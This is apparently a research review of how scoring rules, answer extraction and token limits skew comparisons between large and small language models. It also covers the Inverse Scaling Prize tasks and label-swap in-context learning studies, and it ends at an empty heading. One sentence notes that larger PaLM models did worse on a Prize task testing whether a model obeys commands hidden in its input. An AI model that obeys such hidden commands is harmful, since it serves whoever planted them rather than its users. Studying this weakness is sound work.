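The lead fell by 34 to 53 points on the three tests where only the brief prompt asked for a letter as the answer. It fell by 21 points on GSM8K, where the brief prompt asked for under 50 words but didn't specify an answer format. It didn't fall at all on BoolQ, but BoolQ barely tested brevity, because the control prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No" while the brief one allowed ten words including a reason. The BoolQ result therefore gives little support to Hakim's suggestion that reading comprehension benefits from longer answers. GSM8K is the best evidence that brevity itself helps, but it contributes only 13 questions, and regression to the mean applies to them too.

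The ARC-Easy result looks especially suspicious. The small models led by 71.4 points, so the large ones scored at most 28.6%, while guessing among four options would score about 25%. It seems unlikely that writing too much would reduce models of up to 405 billion parameters to guessing on school science questions. More likely, many of their answers were right but contained no letter that the scoring program could find. Choosing questions that large models had failed would also have lowered their score.

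The extraction rules had other flaws. CommonsenseQA has five options, but the program didn't look for E. This affects models of every size, so it doesn't explain why smaller ones did better. For GSM8K, the main rule looked for digits straight after "=", "equals" or "answer is". It would miss "= $36" because of the dollar sign and read "= 1,200" as 1, unless one of the backup rules caught the error.

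Hakim's main defence is a manual check of 200 random responses, in which the program had extracted the answer correctly 98.5% of the time. That is good evidence about the 46,035 responses as a whole, but very weak evidence about the four large models' responses to the 115 questions, which are the ones that matter here. These make up 1% of the total, so a random sample of 200 would include about two of them. Extraction errors are also likely to be more common among them, because Hakim picked questions that large models seemed to get wrong.

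The outputs also stopped at 512 tokens, so a model that hadn't reached its answer by then would lose the point. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) shows that such a limit can reverse the order of two model sizes. On 198 graduate-level science questions with a 512-token limit, Llama 8B scored 21.2% and Llama 70B scored 13.6%. With 1,024 tokens, the 70B model scored 40.9%, and no other model scored above 27.8%. But on the easy GSM8K problems, the 70B model led even with 256 tokens. The large models' median response in Hakim's control condition was 197 tokens, so the limit probably cut off only a minority of their responses.

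Guedes de Souza and Panisson's data also show that greedy decoding doesn't remove chance. In 1,193 cases, a model gave a complete, correct answer under a low token limit and a complete, wrong one under a higher limit. A limit of this kind normally just cuts off the output without changing the text before that point, so an answer that finished under the low limit should have been identical under the higher one. Small differences between runs are therefore a more likely cause than overthinking, which is their explanation, especially as the worst-affected model, Llama 8B, ran on three different hosting services. With one greedy run per model, as in Hakim's study, the result on a borderline question can still depend on chance.

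### One set of answers under different scorers

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of scoring is to score the same outputs by several rules. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) did this for two Qwen3 models on 500 maths problems, with eight responses to each problem. The models were told to end with a line of the form "Answer: X", but they had been trained to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

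| Scoring rule | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds only "Answer: X" and compares it as text | 18.55 | 35.05 |
| Also finds boxed answers and compares them as text | 78.15 | 71.73 |
| Finds boxed answers and compares them as mathematics | 96.35 | 94.53 |

The 14B model leads by 16 points under the first rule, which is closer to a test of format compliance, and trails by six under the second. Under the third rule, which treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, the gap is under two points. Someone who saw only the scores under the second rule might conclude that the larger model is clearly worse at maths.

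The same post gives a good reason to doubt that brevity made Hakim's large models more accurate. It describes how developers trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter solutions, which cut a typical response from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The model's score under the strictest rule rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, while its score under the most tolerant rule fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. The shorter responses used plainer notation and more often ended with "Answer: X", so the strict program could read them. When the developers also counted correct answers that the tolerant rule had missed, accuracy was almost the same before and after the training.

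Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, looked at 36 models on 15 tests. They asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" and scored the outputs with pattern-matching rules. They then compared those scores with the verdicts of a language model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. These are the percentage points that the pattern-matching rules took off each model's accuracy:

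| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 3B | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.8 | 10.3 |

The loss in score under the formatting rules doesn't change steadily with model size. The rules lowered Llama 70B's score far more than Llama 8B's on maths, but far less on multiple choice. Qwen3-32B's multiple-choice loss came almost entirely from the comparison step, after the scoring program had found an answer, so it isn't evidence that the model failed to follow the formatting rules.

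The scoring program couldn't find an answer in over 60% of Llama 70B's maths outputs, which accounts for 29.0 of the 30.4 points the model lost in maths. For Llama 8B, the same problem accounts for only 0.8 points. Running out of tokens can't easily explain the difference, since the judge found a right answer in many of the outputs that the program couldn't parse. The 70B model apparently departed from the requested ending far more often than the 8B model. Its low score therefore understates its mathematical ability, but may be one of the clearest cases of a larger model following a format worse than a smaller one in the same family.

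Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a similar problem. In the thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why this large model scored so far below its relatives on maths. The maintainers replied that its answers didn't end with the required "The final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct". The examples in the prompt showed this ending. In another thread, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes argued that users care about right answers. The maintainers said that copying a format from examples is also a useful skill, for instance when writing data in a set layout. That is fair, but a score labelled as maths shouldn't depend so heavily on copying a format.

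Hugging Face later replaced the scorer with Math-Verify, which finds answers in many forms and compares them mathematically. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average maths score across all 3,751 models on the leaderboard rose by 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. The top 20 in maths changed completely, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

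However, fixing the extractor doesn't always help the larger model. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues counted how often Qwen3 models put a right answer in a box, where a program that looked for "Answer:" missed it. This happened in 18.1% of the 4B model's responses, 9.5% of the 8B's, 3.9% of the 14B's and 2.7% of the 32B's, so the larger models were better at switching from their usual format. Even after the researchers counted the missed answers as correct, the 8B model led the 32B by 64.8% to 51.1%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the 32B was slightly ahead on the main test. The "Answer:" instruction may have harmed the larger model's reasoning, or the program's exact text comparison may have rejected right answers.

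Extraction errors sometimes explain very few of the missing answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rechecked 160 responses in which the extractor had found no answer, and only two contained a valid one.

### Code fences and missing JSON

A program that reads JSON can give a model a score of 0% even when most of its answers are right. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77% to 85% of GSM8K problems but scored 0% for valid JSON when the prompt didn't mention a format. GPT-4o solved 84.3% and also scored 0%. None of these models had disobeyed an instruction, because the prompt hadn't asked for JSON. When the prompt did ask for it, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o still scored 0% because they put code fences around their output, although 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were right.

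Removing code fences before scoring solves only part of the problem. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on a task with detailed rules for each JSON field. Code fences were the most common failure, with 681 cases, but only 48.0% of those outputs were valid once the fences were removed. Most of the rest broke a length limit, which the parser had not reported because it stopped at the fence. A prompt that suppresses fences can therefore appear to cause length errors that were already there.

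Asking a model not to use code fences doesn't always work. In *Less Is More* (2026), a small model running on a phone used them in most early responses, and still used them in 20% to 30% after the prompt forbade them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026), software that forces a model to produce valid JSON removed every malformed output, although one model, gpt-oss 20B, stopped responding altogether. Such software is useful in a working product, but it hides whether the model would have followed the format without it.

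Outputs cut off at the token limit are also invalid JSON, because they lack their closing brackets. *templar* (2026) examined 409 outputs from a system that writes templates for medical reports. Even after the program had removed fences, 115 failed to parse, mostly because they were cut short. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) raised one Qwen model's limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Invalid outputs became much rarer and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on the valid outputs stayed about the same. If the larger model in a family writes longer responses, a low limit can make it look worse at both the task and the format.

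### Checks that remove these faults

The simplest check is to save both models' outputs and score them under several rules. For JSON, the report should give how many outputs parse as they are, how many parse once code fences are removed, and how many of those meet every other rule. For maths, it should compare a strict extractor with one like Math-Verify. If the models' ranking changes, it depends partly on the choice of scorer. A person should also read a sample of each model's failures, since an extractor that works 98.5% of the time overall can still fail often on one model's outputs.

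The researchers should record which outputs hit the token limit, then raise the limit until almost none do. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compare models only on questions that every model finished. This removes the direct effect of cut-offs but skews the comparison toward easier questions, so a higher limit is better where the budget allows.

To avoid selection on the outcome, a researcher can split the models into halves with a similar mix of families, choose the inverse problems using one half, and measure the gap using the other. If the gap was mostly luck, it will shrink sharply in the second half. Hakim's study would need more large models for this to work well, because it has only four, all from one family.

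Separating brevity from answer form takes four prompts. For a multiple-choice question, they could be:

| | No answer form stated | Letter required at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | the question alone | "Explain your answer, then end with the letter." |
| Short | "Answer in one sentence." | "Answer with the letter and one sentence." |

Hakim's multiple-choice comparison used only the top-left and bottom-right prompts. If large models improve as soon as the prompt requires a letter, even with no limit on length, then the extractor was the main problem. If they improve only when the response has to be short, that supports Hakim's explanation. A fifth prompt that only rewords the question would show how much accuracy changes when the models answer again.

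For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on MathIF, answer extraction is an unlikely cause of the gap in compliance, because the program checks the constraints without extracting the answer. Cut-off responses are a more plausible cause, since they would lack any closing phrase or final quotation mark the prompt required. Counting them for each model would show whether they account for any of the 29-problem difference.

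## What did the Inverse Scaling Prize find about instructions that go against habit?

The Inverse Scaling Prize found that larger models were often more likely than smaller ones to give a familiar answer when the prompt asked for an unfamiliar one. The results date from 2022 and 2023, and most of the models had no post-training. The pattern weakened when researchers tested a bigger model or added one solved example to the prompt. None of the tasks involved JSON or bullet points, so the results are only indirect evidence about formatting.

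### How the contest worked

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* lists $100,000 for a grand prize and $150,000 for the other prizes. Contestants had to write at least 300 examples of their task and show results from several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers received 99 entries over two rounds. They gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 each and no second or grand prizes, mainly because no contestant made a strong enough case that failing the task would matter in the real world.

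Contestants could have kept only the examples that large GPT-3 models happened to fail, which is the selection problem in Hakim's brevity study. As a check, McKenzie and colleagues also ran the entries on unreleased Anthropic models and on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, none of which contestants could use. The check was good but not perfect, because the organisers used those results to choose the winners and sent first-round contestants their scores before the second round.

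Wrong labels can also make better models score lower, for example if someone swapped the labels on a set of easy true-or-false questions. To check for this, workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, answered at least 50 examples from each winning task. They agreed with the contestants' labels 98% to 100% of the time, so people could do these tasks easily.

### What the score measures

On ten of the eleven tasks, the model didn't write an answer. As with the misspelling "prios" earlier, the scoring program compared the probabilities that the model gave to a short list of possible answers. With one right and one wrong answer, it calculated

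P(right) = p(right answer) / ( p(right answer) + p(wrong answer) )

and the loss on that example was −log P(right). The published charts mostly show accuracy, which counts an example as correct if the right answer has the higher probability.

Suppose a model gives "prios" a probability of 2%, "priors" 6%, and all other words together 92%. The formula leaves out the other words, so P(right) is 25% and the model fails. If the model had been writing freely, it would most likely have written neither word.

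This method avoids the extraction faults and token limits that spoil other comparisons. But it doesn't measure how often a model would disobey the instruction in normal use. Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes. If P(right) slipped from 51% to 49% on every example, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero. This may partly explain the results on Modus Tollens, a logic task on which most model series went from near 100% accuracy to near 0%. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model with a slight lean towards "No" would get them all wrong.

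### Five instructions that go against habit

Five of the winning tasks come closest to following a format:

| Task | Example | Answer requested | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains "prios" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
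| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue A, B, A, B, A so that it ends "unexpectedly" | A | B |
| Sig Figs | Express 93786.33378597 to 2 significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |

On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the errors in the text, and larger ones corrected them more often. The 7,344 examples include misspellings, singular words made plural, and famous quotations with one word changed. Post-training apparently made the problem worse, as accuracy fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's models trained with human feedback and in OpenAI's FeedME models, which are GPT-3 models fine-tuned on outputs that people had rated highly. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, since developers train such models to follow instructions. The reason may be that people rate correctly spelled text more highly. The Anthropic result is a little less certain, because those models are designed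 for dialogue and the organisers gave them plain text.

Accuracy fell most consistently on Memo Trap, where it dropped with every increase in size in most model series. PaLM and Meta's OPT recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both still went from above chance to below it. GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. The organisers worried that a model might write the usual ending, "fonder", and then continue to a new one, which would still follow the instruction. Their published example prevents this by putting a full stop after each option.

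The results for Redefine were noisier, but the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. In some examples, getting the wrong answer takes a skill that small models lack. One prompt tells the model to treat "998+109" as text, without computing anything, and give the first digit. The correct answer is 9. A model that does the sum anyway gets 1,107 and answers 1, while a model that can't add is less likely to make that mistake.

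Pattern Match Suppression is weak evidence that small models follow instructions better, because hardly any model followed the task's instruction. The smallest models in most series scored a little above zero, and nearly all the larger ones scored zero. The exceptions were GPT-4 and the FeedME version of GPT-3, so post-training may have helped. The word "unexpectedly" also makes the instruction vague, since an ending of C would be even less expected than A.

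Sig Figs is the task most like formatting, because it concerns how to write a number. The smallest models in every series scored at about chance. In most series, accuracy then fell well below chance as the larger models learned to round by decimal places instead of significant figures, as they had been asked to do. Chinchilla and OPT stayed near chance, and PaLM recovered at larger sizes.

### Two explanations for a falling curve

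McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on the first three tasks to a strong prior. A model draws on both its training and the prompt, and in these tasks the two conflict. The researchers hypothesise that larger models rely more heavily on their training. Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, told Communications of the ACM that models "still can't let go of some of the stronger biases".

A larger model could fail in this way even if it also paid more attention to the prompt. Here is an invented example, in which the odds from the prompt and the odds from habit multiply:

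| Model | Prompt favours "prios" by | Habit favours "priors" by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 9 to 1 | 2 to 1 | "prios", by 4.5 to 1 |
| Larger | 20 to 1 | 50 to 1 | "priors", by 2.5 to 1 |

The larger model is better at identifying that it should copy the sentence, but its ability to predict the usual spelling has improved even faster. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that the model is worse at interpreting the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues cite independent evidence that such habits grow with size, from an earlier study in which a model ten times as large memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. Models also memorise text much more readily if it appears many times, as famous quotations do.

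They attribute the results on Pattern Match Suppression and Sig Figs to a distractor task, an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. The clearest example is another prize-winning task, NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary questions. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. A small model can't handle such questions, so it guesses and gets half of them right. A medium-sized model knows that beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not", so it answers "dog" and is consistently wrong. A large enough model would notice the "not" and answer "pigeon".

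Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks could explain all eleven prize-winning tasks. In their account, the smallest models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they should score at about chance. That fits Sig Figs and NeQA, but not Resisting Correction or Redefine, where the smallest PaLM model could already do the real task, scoring 92.6% and 71.5%. A strong prior explains those two results better because it allows small models to start with high accuracy.

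Pattern Match Suppression fits the distractor account poorly for the opposite reason. The smallest PaLM scored 4.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it could already continue an alternating pattern. Continuing the pattern looks more like a habit that even very small models have.

The two explanations also have different implications for still larger models. If the cause is a distractor, performance should recover once a model is capable enough to do the real task. If the cause is a strong prior, the outcome is harder to predict, because larger models might learn when to trust the prompt over their training, or their habits might keep getting stronger.

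### Similar falls with different training data

Performance on Memo Trap fell with model size in a similar way in every series, even though the models came from several companies that had assembled their own training text. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't sensitive to the corpus or to common variations in pretraining. This counts against blaming one developer's data mixture, such as OpenAI's for GPT-3, and points to a cause that all the series share.

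The shared cause could still be in the data. Any large collection of web text probably contains "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" many times, and other endings only rarely. Models from all the developers would then have learned the same habit, and the larger models would have learned it better. So the Memo Trap result makes it unlikely that the cause is a peculiarity of one corpus, but it doesn't count against a feature that most corpora share.

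According to Wei and colleagues, every size of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and every size of the Anthropic models on 400 billion, so extra training text is also unlikely to explain why the larger models did worse. Size is nearly the only difference between models within each series.

By the same reasoning, a habit learned from text that all developers use should make larger models worse in most families. Qwen3's MathIF score drops from 14B to 32B, but the models that DeepSeek trained at those two sizes don't show the same drop. If the drop isn't due to chance, it probably has a cause specific to Qwen3, such as its data or post-training.

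Training data may matter more on other tasks. In Repetitive Algebra, the prompt contains a series of solved problems that have the same answer as the final question, then one with a different answer. Larger Anthropic, DeepMind Gopher and GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones in the same series, while PaLM improved steadily with size and OPT mostly improved or recovered. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some training sets may reward copying the most recent answer more than others do.

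### What happened with a bigger model

Wei and colleagues ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, using the original prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as Chinchilla, the most heavily trained model in the original contest. On six tasks, performance followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as the models grew. Performance on Repetitive Algebra improved with each increase in size. Larger models still did worse on the other four tasks, which were Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection (which tests whether a model obeys commands hidden in its input) and Into the Unknown (which asks what new information would help to answer a question).

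These are PaLM's accuracy scores on the five tasks above, with the original prompt and with one solved example added:

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 1B, one example | 540B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
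| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 74.2 |

The term "U-shaped" makes the results sound better than they were. On Memo Trap, the rise from 31.0% to 40.2% is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, but the 540B model was still 14 points behind the 1B model. In four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model scored lower than the smallest, although on NeQA the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The largest model scored higher than the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging bets.

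The left side of the U also depends heavily on the 1B model, which was trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others. Without it, the scores on Resisting Correction would rise at every step, from 72.8% to 76.7% to 82.7%. The same is true of Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect. So on all three tasks, the biggest of the three PaLM models from the original release was the best choice.

Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the largest model's score on all five tasks and put it ahead of the smallest model on each. On the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling, the curves became U-shaped or flat. Since an example doesn't change the model's parameters, the 540B model must already have had more ability than its original scores suggested. The example may have clarified a vague instruction or shown the model that the unfamiliar answer was the intended one.

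The results depend on how the example is chosen, though. The scores above come from a version that paired each question with a different, randomly chosen example. When Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question, Redefine stayed roughly flat, but the 540B model's score on Pattern Match Suppression dropped from 24.4% to 0.2%, below the 1B model's 2.8%. One example therefore removed the inverse trend on that task only when it was chosen randomly for each question.

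More examples don't always help either. In the original contest, every model the organisers tested with more examples did worse on Sig Figs. On Resisting Correction, accuracy at first improved as the organisers added examples, then fell at the two highest numbers they tried.

Wei and colleagues got larger gains on some tasks by including the reasoning in the fixed example. The 540B model reached 82.5% on Memo Trap and 52.2% on Pattern Match Suppression, but on Sig Figs it scored 32.5%, down from 72.8% with the same example and no reasoning. These scores aren't fully comparable with the others, because the models had to write an answer after the words "So the answer is", and a program checked for an exact match. The 1B model's score on Resisting Correction fell from 96.1% to 0.8%, which looks more like a failure to produce a readable answer than an inability to copy. The method also requires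 someone to write a suitable example for each task. In the published version of their paper, Wei and colleagues report that just telling the model to think step by step had only a limited effect.

### How two improving skills can make a U

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested the distractor explanation on an expanded version of NeQA. They treated a negated question as a combination of two skills: knowing the answer to the plain question, and noticing the negation. Let q be the chance that a model answers the plain question correctly, and s the chance that it treats the negated question differently. With two options, its accuracy on negated questions is

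A = q·s + (1 − q)(1 − s)

If the model notices the "not", it switches to the other option, which is right whenever it knew the plain answer. If it misses the "not", it is right only when it would have got the plain question wrong. Here are some invented values:

| Model | q | s | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Large | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Very large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

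Knowing the facts (q) and noticing the negation (s) both improve at every step, but accuracy (A) falls and then recovers. For a fixed s, a small gain in q changes A by 2s − 1 times that gain. This factor is negative when s is below one half, so knowing more facts makes the model less accurate until it notices the negation at least half the time.

To measure the skills separately, Zhang and colleagues asked models the plain questions, then asked whether pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" were the same or different. Guessing gives 50% on the pairs, so they calculated s as (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5. The table below uses their results for OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, and adds what the formula would predict:

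| Model | Plain questions (%) | Sentence pairs (%) | Negated questions, predicted (%) | Negated questions, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 41 | 63 | 54 | 61 |
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula gets the shape right but makes the U much too deep. Some of the error is sampling noise, since the test had only 100 questions, but the 22-point gap for davinci-v3 is too large to be noise alone. A model that can tell two sentences apart evidently doesn't always use the difference when it answers a question. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain trends and don't claim that it predicts exact scores. They drew the 100 questions from sets on which larger models did clearly better at the plain versions, which probably made the fall steeper.

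The recovery in this table may come from better training rather than size. The first four models are in order of size, and their accuracy on negated questions only falls, from 61% to 31%. The last two, where accuracy rises, are newer versions of davinci. The prompt also affected how accuracy changed with size. The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell from 54% to 33% as size increased. When the prompt told them to handle a negation by picking the wrong answer to the question without it, accuracy fell and then rose with size, ending at 51%. With worked reasoning in the prompt, it rose from 48% to 65%.

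The team also showed that training data can determine how performance changes with model size. They took sentences labelled as positive or negative, added "This does suggest it is good" or "bad" to most of them, and used "does not suggest" in the rest. They then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on this text and asked the models to complete the negated version. When 0.01% of the training sentences contained the negation, larger models did worse. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and at 1% larger models did better. Training on the data three times instead of once had a similar effect to adding more negations.

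This is good evidence that an instruction can be too rare in training for larger models to benefit from their size. The same could happen with formatting, for example if a training set contained plenty of fenced JSON but very few requests to leave out the fence. But the experiment used small models and one artificial sentence pattern, so it doesn't show whether this affects modern assistants.

### Tests on newer models

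The closest thing to a rerun of these older results on recent models is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the eleven tasks, all but Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. Results mostly stayed flat or improved as the models reasoned for longer. All three models improved on Resisting Correction. On Modus Tollens, they scored above 98% however long they reasoned, while some earlier models had scored near zero.

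Memo Trap was the exception again. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly, although reasoning for longer didn't lower its score further. Both OpenAI models improved with more reasoning.

This experiment varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so it can't show whether larger models in the same family still do worse. The test also differed from the original in that the models wrote out their answers and the instructions told them to choose from the options provided. Listing "heavy" and "fonder" side by side gives a model a hint that the original prompt didn't.

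Rerunning the contest's tasks on several sizes of a current model family would be more informative than the old curves, but researchers still rely on them. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, illustrates inverse scaling with the contest's 2023 charts for Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

Newer evidence suggests that memorised text can still override a prompt. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions with different answers. The better a model could recite the original riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would turn a 50% chance into about 43%. The analysis accounted for differences in overall model ability and riddle difficulty.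 It didn't compare models of different sizes from the same family, but if larger models memorise more riddles, as earlier research on memorisation would suggest, they should be more prone to this kind of mistake.

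## Do larger models still find it harder to drop a learned convention?

Larger models usually have no more trouble than smaller ones dropping a learned convention when the prompt makes clear that it doesn't apply. In recent Qwen families, larger models are much better than smaller ones at giving a deliberately wrong answer or avoiding lists. Older families were less consistent, and in some the larger model did worse. These studies limit the strong-prior explanation but don't refute it, because none of them repeats the Inverse Scaling Prize's subtler tasks, such as copying a misspelling.

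### Calling a good review "negative"

In a classification task, a verbalizer is the rule for which word to output for each category. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, changed that rule to see whether models would follow it against their habits. They used three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Output for a positive film review | Output for a negative one |
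|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
| Neutral | an unrelated word, such as "foo" or "lake" | its partner, such as "bar" or "river" |
| Unnatural | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

Each rule was tested on 100 examples from each of nine datasets, which covered sentiment, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts contained no solved examples, and a program extracted the answer from the text the model wrote.

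Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral instructions. With unnatural ones, the results varied by model family. Google's Flan-T5 got worse and then better as size increased, across five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Meta's OPT-IML did worse at 30 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, while Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT models improved with size. But Li and colleagues tested only two sizes each of OPT-IML and Vicuna, and OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of some of its models, so only Flan-T5 has enough known sizes to plot a curve.

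Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently identified the right category but gave its usual name. A model that breaks the rule in this way scores lower as it gets better at the underlying task, as medium-sized models did on the Prize's negated questions.

The hardest rule swapped the category names. ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50% on it, which Li and colleagues compare to random guessing, but their results varied widely between datasets. On one set of film reviews, both models nearly always followed the swap, with ChatGPT doing 1% better than with normal names and GPT-4 5% worse. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they almost never followed it, and their accuracy fell by 96% and 99%, to almost nothing.

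Li and colleagues suggest that the second task leaves the models less capacity for the swap because it takes more reasoning. In support of this, telling the two models to think step by step helped a lot on such tasks and had much less effect on sentiment. With that instruction, the larger Vicuna and OPT-IML models also went from worse than the smaller ones at swapping names to better, though both still scored below 50%.

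### Examples with the labels swapped

A prompt can also teach an unusual rule through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from solved examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each category with the labels swapped, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the swap would score far below 50%.

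When the labels in the examples were swapped, small models mostly kept to the true labels, while large ones followed the examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it gave the swapped label about 77% of the time. The trend was similar in every family, including PaLM, whose three sizes were trained on the same data with the same protocol.

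Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. When examples had wrong labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never dropped below chance, even when every label was wrong. With "foo" and "bar" as the labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points and almost matched PaLM 62B. Tuning therefore made the models better at learning from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the normal meanings of words even more.

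*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do.

The rate at which the models gave the swapped label is a more useful measure. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 52% to 53% of film reviews after eight examples, so the examples had a large effect. The prompt also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment, which contradicted the examples, so a model that ignored the examples was arguably following instructions.

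Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the pull of the examples and the pull of word meanings separately. They gave four sizes of Qwen3 base model (models without post-training) twelve examples labelled with words such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two words. With normal labels, the examples and the word meanings favour the same answer. With swapped labels, they favour opposite answers. Let N and S be the log-odds of the answer that fits the examples, with normal and swapped labels respectively. Then

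pull of the examples = (N + S)/2

pull of word meaning = (N − S)/2

Converted from log-odds to ordinary odds, the average results are:

| Qwen3 base model | Examples favour their answer by | Word meaning favours the other by | Result with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.9 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | about even |
| 1.7B | 5.6 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | examples, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 4B | 18 to 1 | 12 to 1 | examples, by 1.4 to 1 |
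| 8B | 49 to 1 | 17 to 1 | examples, by 2.9 to 1 |

These measurements involve the same kind of contest between habit and prompt as the invented "prios" example earlier, but the outcome is the opposite. The habit gets stronger with size, as the strong-prior account predicts, but the prompt's influence grows faster.

Gao and Gao found the same kinds of components at every model size. Some of these were attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. These heads reduced the influence of word meanings, and their combined effect grew along with the models' ability to follow swapped labels. Because the study covered only four sizes, this is suggestive evidence that the heads cause the improvement.

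Following the prompt more closely can be a weakness. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from theory that small models concentrate on the most important features of their input, while larger models use more features and are more easily distracted by noise. On this account, larger models follow swapped labels partly because they are more sensitive to everything in the prompt, including mistakes.

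### Breaking the habits of an assistant

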